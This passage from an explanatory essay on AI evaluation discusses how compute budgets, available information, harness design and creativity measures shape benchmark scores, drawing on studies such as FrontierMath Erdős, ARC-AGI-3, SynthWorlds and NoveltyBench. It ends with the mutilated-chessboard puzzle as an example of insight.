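Lean removes the problem of selection but adds the work of writing the proof in a formal language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could therefore find the right argument and still run out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

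An accounting error makes it possible to estimate Astra's score at several budgets. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluators' software calculated its costs at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom afterwards counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. Two qualified, at $218 and $247, and a third had cost $405. Based on this one run, Astra's score would be zero with a limit of $200, two with $300 and three with $500. These figures are approximate, because Astra might have spent differently if it had been given its true budget.

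Epoch made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, often spending more money. Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, including the official run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures had two to five attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. Including the 20 attempts in the table, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the 14 successes would have been spread across about a dozen conjectures. They were spread across five, because the chance of success varied enormously from one conjecture to another, as in the example of models A and B.

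The extra attempts produced some different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

Failure within these budgets is weak evidence that a problem is beyond reach. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

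### What a budget curve isolates

Researchers often plot a model's score against the amount of computation it is allowed when answering. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the experimenter freezes the model's parameters and varies the number of samples, reasoning steps or rounds of checking. This changes the amount of search but not the model, so any reliable difference in score comes from the extra computation and how it is used.

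How a token budget is divided can matter a good deal. A budget of 20,000 tokens allows one long attempt or 20 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, and if a solution needs 15,000 tokens, the short attempts will all fail. *SETS* (2025) tests several ways of dividing each budget and plots the best. *s1* (2025) plots accuracy against the length of a model's reasoning and uses the average slope as one of its measures. The two methods can therefore produce different curves for the same model, even when both are applied carefully. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that no universal law describes such curves, partly because they also depend on the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of the feedback.

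The quality of search is much harder to adjust from outside. It includes which idea the model tries first, when it abandons a line of reasoning and whether it identifies a good answer. An experimenter can replace the selector, as Brown and colleagues did. But directing a model to a particular line of reasoning usually means giving it a fact or a plan, which also changes its information or insight.

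Comparing the curves of two models doesn't solve this. Brown and colleagues found that, for models of the same family on the same task, the curves had similar shapes when they plotted the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. The better model did roughly as well as the other would have done with a fixed multiple of the attempts. That multiple doesn't measure search quality alone, because the larger models in a family usually know more as well, and a model that remembers the right theorem may need only one attempt.

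Puzzles that state all their rules in the prompt reduce this difficulty, because outside facts contribute little to solving them and differences between models depend more on how they search. Gema and colleagues used 200 such logic puzzles, in which the model works out, for example, who lives in which house. The models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest responses, but in their longest they tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made.

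## Available information

Unlike those logic puzzles, most questions have answers that depend on facts the prompt leaves out. The second doctor had a blood result that her colleague never saw and couldn't have worked out by thinking for longer.

A fact can become available to a reasoner in three ways. The reasoner may have learned it in training, as the doctor learned anatomy. Someone may supply it with the question, as a patient hands over a referral letter. Or the reasoner may get it by ordering a blood test or, in a model's case, using a search engine or another tool. In a long task, the fact must also stay available until the reasoner needs it. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it may no longer be able to read something it found an hour ago.

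A model can be good with one source of facts and poor with another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models separately on recall from training, use of a search engine, and faithfulness to supplied documents. The percentages of accurate answers for five of the models are below.

| Model | From memory | With search | From supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
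| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-4.1 recalled three times as many facts as GPT-5 mini but did no better with search and did worse with documents. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the memory and search scores is about 0.5. The three tests use different questions, so subtracting a model's memory score from its search score does not measure how much a search engine helps. The memory score may also depend on how often a model answers when it is unsure, since declining to answer gets no credit.

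### The limit that information sets

Suppose a doctor has two treatments, exactly one of which will work, and given everything she knows, treatment A has a 60% chance of being the right one. If she always chooses A, she will be right for 60% of such patients. Choosing B for some of them at random would lower her accuracy. For example, if she chose A for a random 60% of patients and B for the rest, she would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

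Thinking harder or making more attempts can't get her past 60%. The patients who need A and the patients who need B look identical to her, so any reasoning she applies to one group applies equally to the other.

Now suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever treatment the patient needs. Of 100 patients, 60 need A, and the test picks out 54 of them. The other 40 need B, and it picks out 36 of them. A doctor who follows the test chooses the right treatment for 90 patients.

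The value of information is the improvement a reasoner can expect from choosing after seeing the information instead of before. When the aim is simply to choose correctly, it is

value = (average, over possible results, of the best option's chance of being right once the result is known) − (the best option's chance of being right now)

The test can raise the chance of a correct choice from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If a correct choice is worth £10,000 more than a wrong one, the test is worth up to £3,000.

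The test's value depends on what the doctor already knows. If A had a 95% chance of being right at the start, the same test would be worth nothing. Of 100 patients, the test would point to B for 14, but 9.5 of those would need A, so she should choose A whatever the result. In the original case, a second, independent test of the same accuracy would raise her success rate only from 90% to 91.8%, because it would change her choice only when the first test points to B and the second to A.

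The 60% limit assumes that the doctor has already inferred everything she can from the facts she has. If a line in the patient's record rules out B and she has missed it, better reasoning would help. In mathematics, a well-posed problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so missing information does not limit accuracy in principle.

### With and without the facts

An experimenter can compare the effects of information and of the reasoner by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same questions, both with and without the facts needed to answer them. The difference between the two models' scores when both have the facts is the part of the stronger model's advantage that doesn't come from knowing more.

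*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. The weaker models were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The stronger ones were the same models after training on worked solutions to mathematics problems, which contained little science. To supply the facts, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each question and extracted the general scientific statements from its reasoning. In the comparison condition, the statements came from the tested model's own reasoning. The scores are percentages on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

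| Model | With its own facts | With R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen after mathematics training | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama after mathematics training | 36.2 | 53.8 |

R1's facts added 13 to 18 points, while training added 5 to 10. Both untrained models did better with R1's facts than their trained versions did without them. Training still helped when both versions had the same facts, so its benefit did not come only from better recall.

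The facts alone probably contribute less than the 13 to 18 points. Li and colleagues checked the statements from 300 pieces of reasoning and found none that gave away the answer. But R1 selected those facts while working on the question, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the list may help even a model that already knew every fact on it.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach and sorts questions by whether the documents that come with them contain the information needed for a definite answer. On 115 difficult questions that people had sorted in this way, five models from 2024 answered 71 to 86% correctly when the documents were sufficient and 8 to 23% when they were not. However, the two groups contain different questions, and those with insufficient documents may have been harder anyway.

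The pattern was different on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine two to four facts. With sufficient context, Gemma 27B answered 23% correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83% correctly. Gemma often had the facts it needed but could not combine them. With insufficient context, Gemini still answered 50% correctly. This does not contradict the limit in the treatment example, because "insufficient" describes only the documents. Joren and colleagues found that models could fill the gaps from memory, guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, or correctly guess what an ambiguous question meant.

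A cleaner comparison is to test a model on the same questions without documents ("closed-book") and then with them ("open-book"). Documents raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue, and from 32% to 46.6% on HotpotQA, an easier set. Documents can also change how often a model answers. On questions about recent events and other changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer every question closed-book, but only 18.6% with documents. Some of its improvement may therefore come from attempting questions it had declined.

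### Tests that make memory useless

A closed-book test shows how a model performs with only its memory. Testing it without memory requires questions about things it cannot have learned. To create such questions, *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses thousands of connected facts from a public database and presents them in two sets of documents, one with the real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Each of the 1,200 questions has a version for each set, and both versions require the same steps.

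Without documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 in the real world and almost zero in the renamed one. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. When the researchers supplied all the necessary documents, along with some irrelevant ones, the gap closed, and some models did slightly better in the renamed world. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real world can distract a model from the documents it is given.

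Other benchmarks use specialist or newly written material. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from long documents that experts wrote for the benchmark or drew from obscure fields. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 tasks when the documents were removed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the benchmark's requirements to the task or its documents, so models that still fail with the documents have usually missed or misused something they were given. Twelve existing methods for handling long documents improved little on putting the whole text in the prompt.

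*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), from a team at ByteDance, divides the process further. A model gets a research question from recent theoretical science in one of four forms: alone, with a list of the concepts needed, with documents that contain those concepts, or with the same documents plus irrelevant ones on the same topic. The difference between the first two scores measures the effect of missing knowledge. The difference between the second and third measures how hard it is to extract the concepts from the documents, and the difference between the last two measures the harm done by distraction.

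The team used only questions that a test model failed three times without the concepts, then got right at least once and wrong at least once with them. This selection partly explains a large gain from the concepts, so the gain doesn't show how often missing knowledge is the obstacle in ordinary scientific work. Comparisons among models on the same questions are more informative.

Some models did worse with the full set of documents than with the question alone. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with the documents, since it could ignore them, so these losses reflect how the models handled the documents. Models also sometimes named the right concept but failed to carry out the procedure it describes.

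### Knowing what to look up

In the treatment example, someone had already chosen the test. A doctor who chooses the test herself must think of the possible explanations, predict what each test would show if each explanation were true, and judge whether any result would change her decision. If she never thinks of a clot, she won't order the blood test for one. Getting information therefore depends on search and, sometimes, on creativity or insight.

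Models face the same difficulty when they look things up. Gu and colleagues also tested a system that searches the documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. A single round of searching improved scores in both worlds, but more in the real one, so the gap widened by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between reasoning and searching narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, compared with using no documents. The search system, which relies on a language model, found fewer of the necessary documents in the renamed world throughout, which suggests that knowing something about a subject makes it easier to find out more.

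A second task showed this more directly. Models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to the actor Ryan Reynolds. When models could see only the links, they reached the target 20 to 30 percentage points more often in the real world than in the fictional one. A model that knows both men are Canadian might try the University of Toronto first, but it has no such reason to try the University of Metrovale. Letting the models read the pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini.

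Even recalling a fact from training can depend on reasoning. Li and colleagues took the facts that the mathematics-trained Qwen had used in its reasoning about science questions and gave them to the untrained version. On MMLU-Pro, another broad set of multiple-choice questions, the untrained version scored 63.7% with these facts, compared with 59.0% with facts from its own reasoning. Yet when both versions were quizzed directly on such facts, the untrained one answered 82.5% correctly and the trained one 81.5%. The untrained version had the knowledge but did not recall it when a question required it.

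A wrong answer in a closed-book test may mean that the model lacks a fact or failed to recall it. One way to tell is to ask for the fact separately. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) does this by pairing each question about clinical trials with a check on the knowledge it requires. A model that passes the check has the fact, but the check also prompts the model to recall it.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places tasks on a continuum between recall and reasoning instead of sorting them into two kinds. Yang (2025) found in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that larger models improve in both knowledge and reasoning, though more in knowledge, so comparing models of different sizes doesn't separate the two.

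### What stays in view

A model may find a fact during a long task and later lose access to it, depending partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to its task. The harness passes instructions and observations to the model, carries out the model's actions, and determines which tools the model has and which earlier text it can still read.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed, then squared, with a maximum of 100%. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for that level.

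In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, used for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense older material when the conversation gets too long. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six reasoning-effort settings.

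| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores with each harness and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

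The two columns differ in how much of its earlier work the model can still use. Both use the same model, so a difference in models cannot explain the gap. The adapter also supplies no facts about the games, because the Standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action in the official harness and had to interpret the game afresh. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest observations and moves.

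This makes the gap hard to assign to a single dimension. A model that loses an old observation has less information, but one that loses a conclusion must also use tokens to reach it again. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The Standard harness also tests how well the model judges what will be worth remembering and writes it down, which the adapter partly does for it.

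The harness does not explain all of the improvement either. With both of OpenAI's settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's results on the partly private set. The comparison is rough because the games differ and OpenAI ran this test itself, but it suggests that keeping the reasoning helps more when the reasoning is good.

A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a particular game. The Decoder reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would exclude such harnesses but allow general settings that every customer can use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts that using different settings for different developers may make comparisons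 less equal, as long as the settings and costs are clear.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness score compares models under identical conditions, while the other measures how well each model performs with the tools its developer designed for it. News coverage often mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

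## Creativity

A doctor can have every relevant fact and still not think of the flattened vein. That suggestion is original because few doctors would make it, and good because it could be true and a scan could check it. Psychologists often call this combination "novel and appropriate". Blaming the full moon would be original but worthless, while a torn muscle is a sensible explanation that many doctors would suggest.

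The philosopher Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet compares time to a pickpocket. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new opening in chess. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, which allows ideas that nobody could have had before. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy and Einstein's relativity as standard examples. Transformational creativity is the hardest kind to test. It overlaps with insight because changing the rules often means representing the problem differently.

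A broad search doesn't always produce many original ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Removing near-duplicates left about 5%, or roughly 200 ideas per topic.

More attempts do help when a good idea is merely rare, but a more creative model would need fewer of them.

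### Ten answers to one question

The alternative uses task asks people to list uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick. Scorers count the uses (fluency) and the different types of use (flexibility), and check how rare each use is among other people's answers (originality). In the invented example below, 100 people each gave one use for a brick other than building, and a panel rated how well each use would work.

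| Use for a brick | People who gave it | Usefulness out of 10 | Originality rank | Quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a door open | 30 | 9.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Weigh down papers | 21 | 8.2 | 9 | 3 |
| Hammer in a tent peg | 14 | 6.9 | 8 | 5 |
| Prop up a wobbly table | 11 | 7.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Lift it for exercise | 9 | 5.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Crush it to make red paint | 6 | 5.1 | 5 | 7 |
| Carve it into a chess piece | 4 | 4.3 | 4 | 8 |
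| Heat it, wrap it and warm a bed | 3 | 8.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Use it as a raft | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 9 |
| Feed it to the cat | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 10 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, and only the bed-warmer is near the top of both. How a test combines the scores also matters. The doorstop and the cat food have the same average rank, 5.5, although only the doorstop is useful. Multiplying an answer's usefulness by the share of people who did not give it separates the two, scoring the bed-warmer 8.3, the doorstop 6.4 and the cat food 1.1.

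Scoring answers only by rarity rewards nonsense. It also favors long lists, since someone who names 40 uses is more likely to hit on a rare one than someone who names ten, and a language model can easily write hundreds. The model may also have seen answers to the test in its training data, as Schapiro and colleagues mention. Rarity also depends on the comparison group, since an answer that few people give might be one that every language model gives.

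Even for people, scores on the test correlate only weakly with self-reported creative achievement, at about 0.17 to 0.22 in meta-analyses that Schapiro and colleagues cite.

### Distance between words

The divergent association task is easier to score. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar contexts. The score is

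100 × the average, over all pairs of words, of (1 − the cosine similarity of their embeddings)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Scorers usually count only the first seven valid nouns.

The score measures how far apart the words are and ignores quality, so a very simple method can score highly. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short program that picks words by their distance from one another. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. A newer version of the task adds a test of quality by requiring every noun to relate to a cue word, such as "rock".

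A model can also do well by memorising one good list. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, and it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. The words within each list were far apart in meaning, but the lists resembled one another.

Training seems to contribute to this pattern. The researchers compared five base models with versions of the same models that developers had trained to follow instructions. The trained versions scored higher (81.4 against 77.4) but used an average of 97 different words across 40 lists, compared with 296 for the base models. Originality within one answer and variety across many answers are therefore different quantities, and training can raise one while lowering the other. Across all the models, neither this test nor the three similar ones in the study significantly predicted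 variety across repeated answers.

### Variety across repeated answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, measured that variety directly. They wrote or collected 1,100 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation, and drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models, most of them released in 2024. A classifier grouped answers that differed only on the surface, so that a story retold with new character names would not count as new. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs.

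The number of groups measures variety. To include quality, Zhang and colleagues imagined a user who reads the first answer and, after each one, has an 80% chance of asking for another. Repeated answers are worth nothing to this user. With p = 0.8 and k = 10 answers,

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × the sum over i of p^(i−1) × (quality of answer i, or 0 if it repeats an earlier one)

A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10.

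| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but it had lower utility than the largest Llama, which suggests that many of its different answers were poor. The smallest Gemma scored higher than the largest Gemma on both variety and utility.

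Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves. Their eight answers were more varied than eight samples from any of three leading models. However, this compares a group with a single model, and one person asked eight times for the best car would probably name the same car each time. When the prompt showed a model its earlier answers and asked for a different one, all three models gave answers about as varied as the group's.

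Different models may also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and drew 50 answers from each to 100 open-ended requests. They compared the embeddings of whole answers. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

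These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues give about 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a guide to the scale. Answers to the same request share a topic, and often a length and tone. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took responses from 43 of the original models and paired those that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, though much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

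The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two visible clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Of the responses from 15 newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% used a river.

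Models clearly favour comparing time to a river here, but people may do the same, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Judging research ideas

A test of research ideas should also compare them with existing work. A program can measure how far an idea's embedding lies from those of published papers, but the distance can also be large for nonsense, for an old idea in unusual wording, or for an old idea whose source is missing from the collection. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of models' ideas with the range in human papers, which could reveal a model that keeps proposing the same type of project. It also notes that language models' reviews give too little weight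 to novelty and too much to technical validity, compared with experts' reviews.

Expert ratings avoid some of these problems. In 2024, Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and matched these by topic with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and experts then did no better than chance at identifying which ones came from a person. In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to show whether the difference in feasibility was real.

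The reviewers had only read proposals, so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry some of them out. They randomly assigned 43 ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours on each and wrote a short paper about it. A further 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores out of 10 were as follows:

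| | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. People's ideas had higher final scores on average, but with only 43 projects, none of the final differences was statistically significant.

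Novelty ratings fell even though the rules forbade substantial changes to the proposed methods, so the ideas were presumably as original as before. Reviewers may find a method less novel when they can see that it doesn't work, or a full paper may make the method's resemblance to earlier work easier to notice. In either case, a novelty rating based on a proposal partly reflects how the proposal presents the idea. Both studies used a model from June 2024 and covered one area of AI research, so they are better evidence about expert ratings than about the ideas of current models.

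### Creativity and general ability

More capable models tend to score higher on creativity benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 67 sets of tasks, including stories, humour and scientific problems. A model's overall creativity score correlated at 0.62 with its score on MMLU-Pro, the paper's measure of general knowledge, and at 0.55 with its score on letter puzzles that use shuffled alphabets to test reasoning. Models that did well in one of the six creative areas usually did well in the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation among the area scores.

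Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity is related to knowledge and reasoning but separable from both. The correlations are consistent with this but don't prove it by themselves, because random error in either score would also keep a correlation below 1.

Schapiro and colleagues predicted each model's scores on three creative writing benchmarks from its MMLU-Pro score, then checked whether creativity tests could predict the remainder, meaning the part of each score that MMLU-Pro did not predict. One was the Remote Associates Test, in which the model must find a word that links three others ("cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake"). It correlated at 0.44 to 0.62 with the benchmark scores but at only 0.08 to 0.28 with the remainders, and none of the correlations with the remainders was statistically significant. The divergent association task correlated at 0.39 to 0.68 with the remainders,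 and all of these correlations were significant. Despite its faults, the divergent association task therefore predicts something about creative writing that general capability does not.

There is a limit to how well any test can do this. If a benchmark correlates at R with general capability, even a test that predicts the benchmark perfectly can correlate with the remainder at no more than

√(1 − R²)

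On Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking, where users vote for the response they prefer, R is 0.87 and the limit is 0.49.

*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) points out that removing the effect of general capability from a creativity score also removes part of creativity, because quality depends partly on language, reasoning and following instructions. Google DeepMind also doubts that a test can isolate creativity.

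Variety across repeated answers tends to fall as capability rises. In the data Schapiro and colleagues analysed, variety correlated with MMLU-Pro scores at −0.59 on the Artificial Hivemind prompts and −0.32 on NoveltyBench. Whether a more capable model counts as more creative therefore depends on whether the test scores one answer or a set of them.

The link between creativity and intelligence is weaker in people. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* cites a meta-analysis with an average correlation of 0.17 and a later one that combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people. Schapiro and colleagues put the upper end of the later results at 0.37, which would mean the two measures share about 14% of their variation. According to *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving*, tests that require a single linking word correlate more strongly with intelligence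 than the alternative uses task does, which resembles the pattern in language models.

The threshold hypothesis holds that creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 but not beyond. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports that among 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13, the relationship changed at an IQ of about 109 for fluency and flexibility, and about 117 for originality. Other studies found no threshold for creative achievement, or found a correlation only among people with high IQs.

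*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of this disagreement to poor methods of analysis. For example, splitting people into two groups at an IQ of 120 can suggest a threshold where none exists. If intelligence and creativity both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.30 throughout, the correlation will be about 0.26 in the lower group and 0.13 in the upper one, because people in the upper group differ less in intelligence.

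Weiss and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis is a misreading of an older claim, that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. On that view, few people with low intelligence are highly creative, while people with high intelligence range from very creative to not creative at all.

### More originality at the same quality

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make a model's answers more varied. A temperature of T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If "river" has an 80% chance of coming next and the only alternative has 20%, a temperature of 2 changes the chances to 67% and 33%.

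A higher temperature also affects tokens where only one continuation makes sense. If the correct token has a 99% chance and there is one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that chance to 91%. Over 20 such tokens, the chance of getting them all right drops from 82% to 15%. Raising the temperature can therefore increase originality while lowering quality. It also doesn't reliably produce new ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named "justice" in every list even at a temperature of 2.

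Some sampling methods exclude very unlikely tokens to avoid the nonsense. Jiang and colleagues tried one called min-p at a temperature of 2. Fewer answers were nearly identical, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that min-p was a fair test of such methods, because human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity.

Telling a model to be creative seems to raise its creativity scores more than switching on reasoning does. When Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" on five tasks, the average score rose by 1.4 times the standard deviation of the models' individual changes, compared with 0.34 times when they switched on reasoning in ten other models. The scores measured novelty and diversity, using embeddings. Although 99.4% of the answers passed a validity check, a valid answer can still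 be worse than the one it replaced.

Embeddings can also count new wording as a new idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five prompts that asked for more original metaphors. All five increased variety as measured by embeddings, and with the strongest prompts the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled. They did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

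Training on preferences could in principle change originality without changing quality. Developers often do this training with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality. If people like two metaphors equally but the reward model scores one higher, training will favour that one and reduce variety without improving quality. Researchers have begun to train for creativity directly. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) evaluates the results of such training with part of NoveltyBench, a benchmark that scores both variety and quality.

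Such training is most likely to preserve quality when a request, such as one for a metaphor, has many equally good answers. For a diagnosis, most unusual answers are worse than the usual one, so a model would have to become better at judging unusual ideas as well as more willing to propose them.

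## Insight

The second doctor added an unusual candidate to the list of causes when she thought of the flattened vein. She also realized that the calf problem and the breathlessness came from one illness, which changed what the causes on the list had to explain. A chessboard puzzle shows the effect of this kind of change more clearly.

Remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard, and 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them exactly?

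Every attempt to cover the damaged chessboard with dominoes fails, but a thousand failures do not prove that the next attempt will fail too. The number of ways to cover a complete board, 12,988,816, gives some idea of how many arrangements a person might try.

Now look at the colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if both were black, 32 white squares and 30 black ones remain. Each domino covers one of each, so after any number of dominoes

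uncovered white squares − uncovered black squares = 2

This difference would have to be 0 on a fully covered board, so the task is impossible. The argument works just as quickly on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares.

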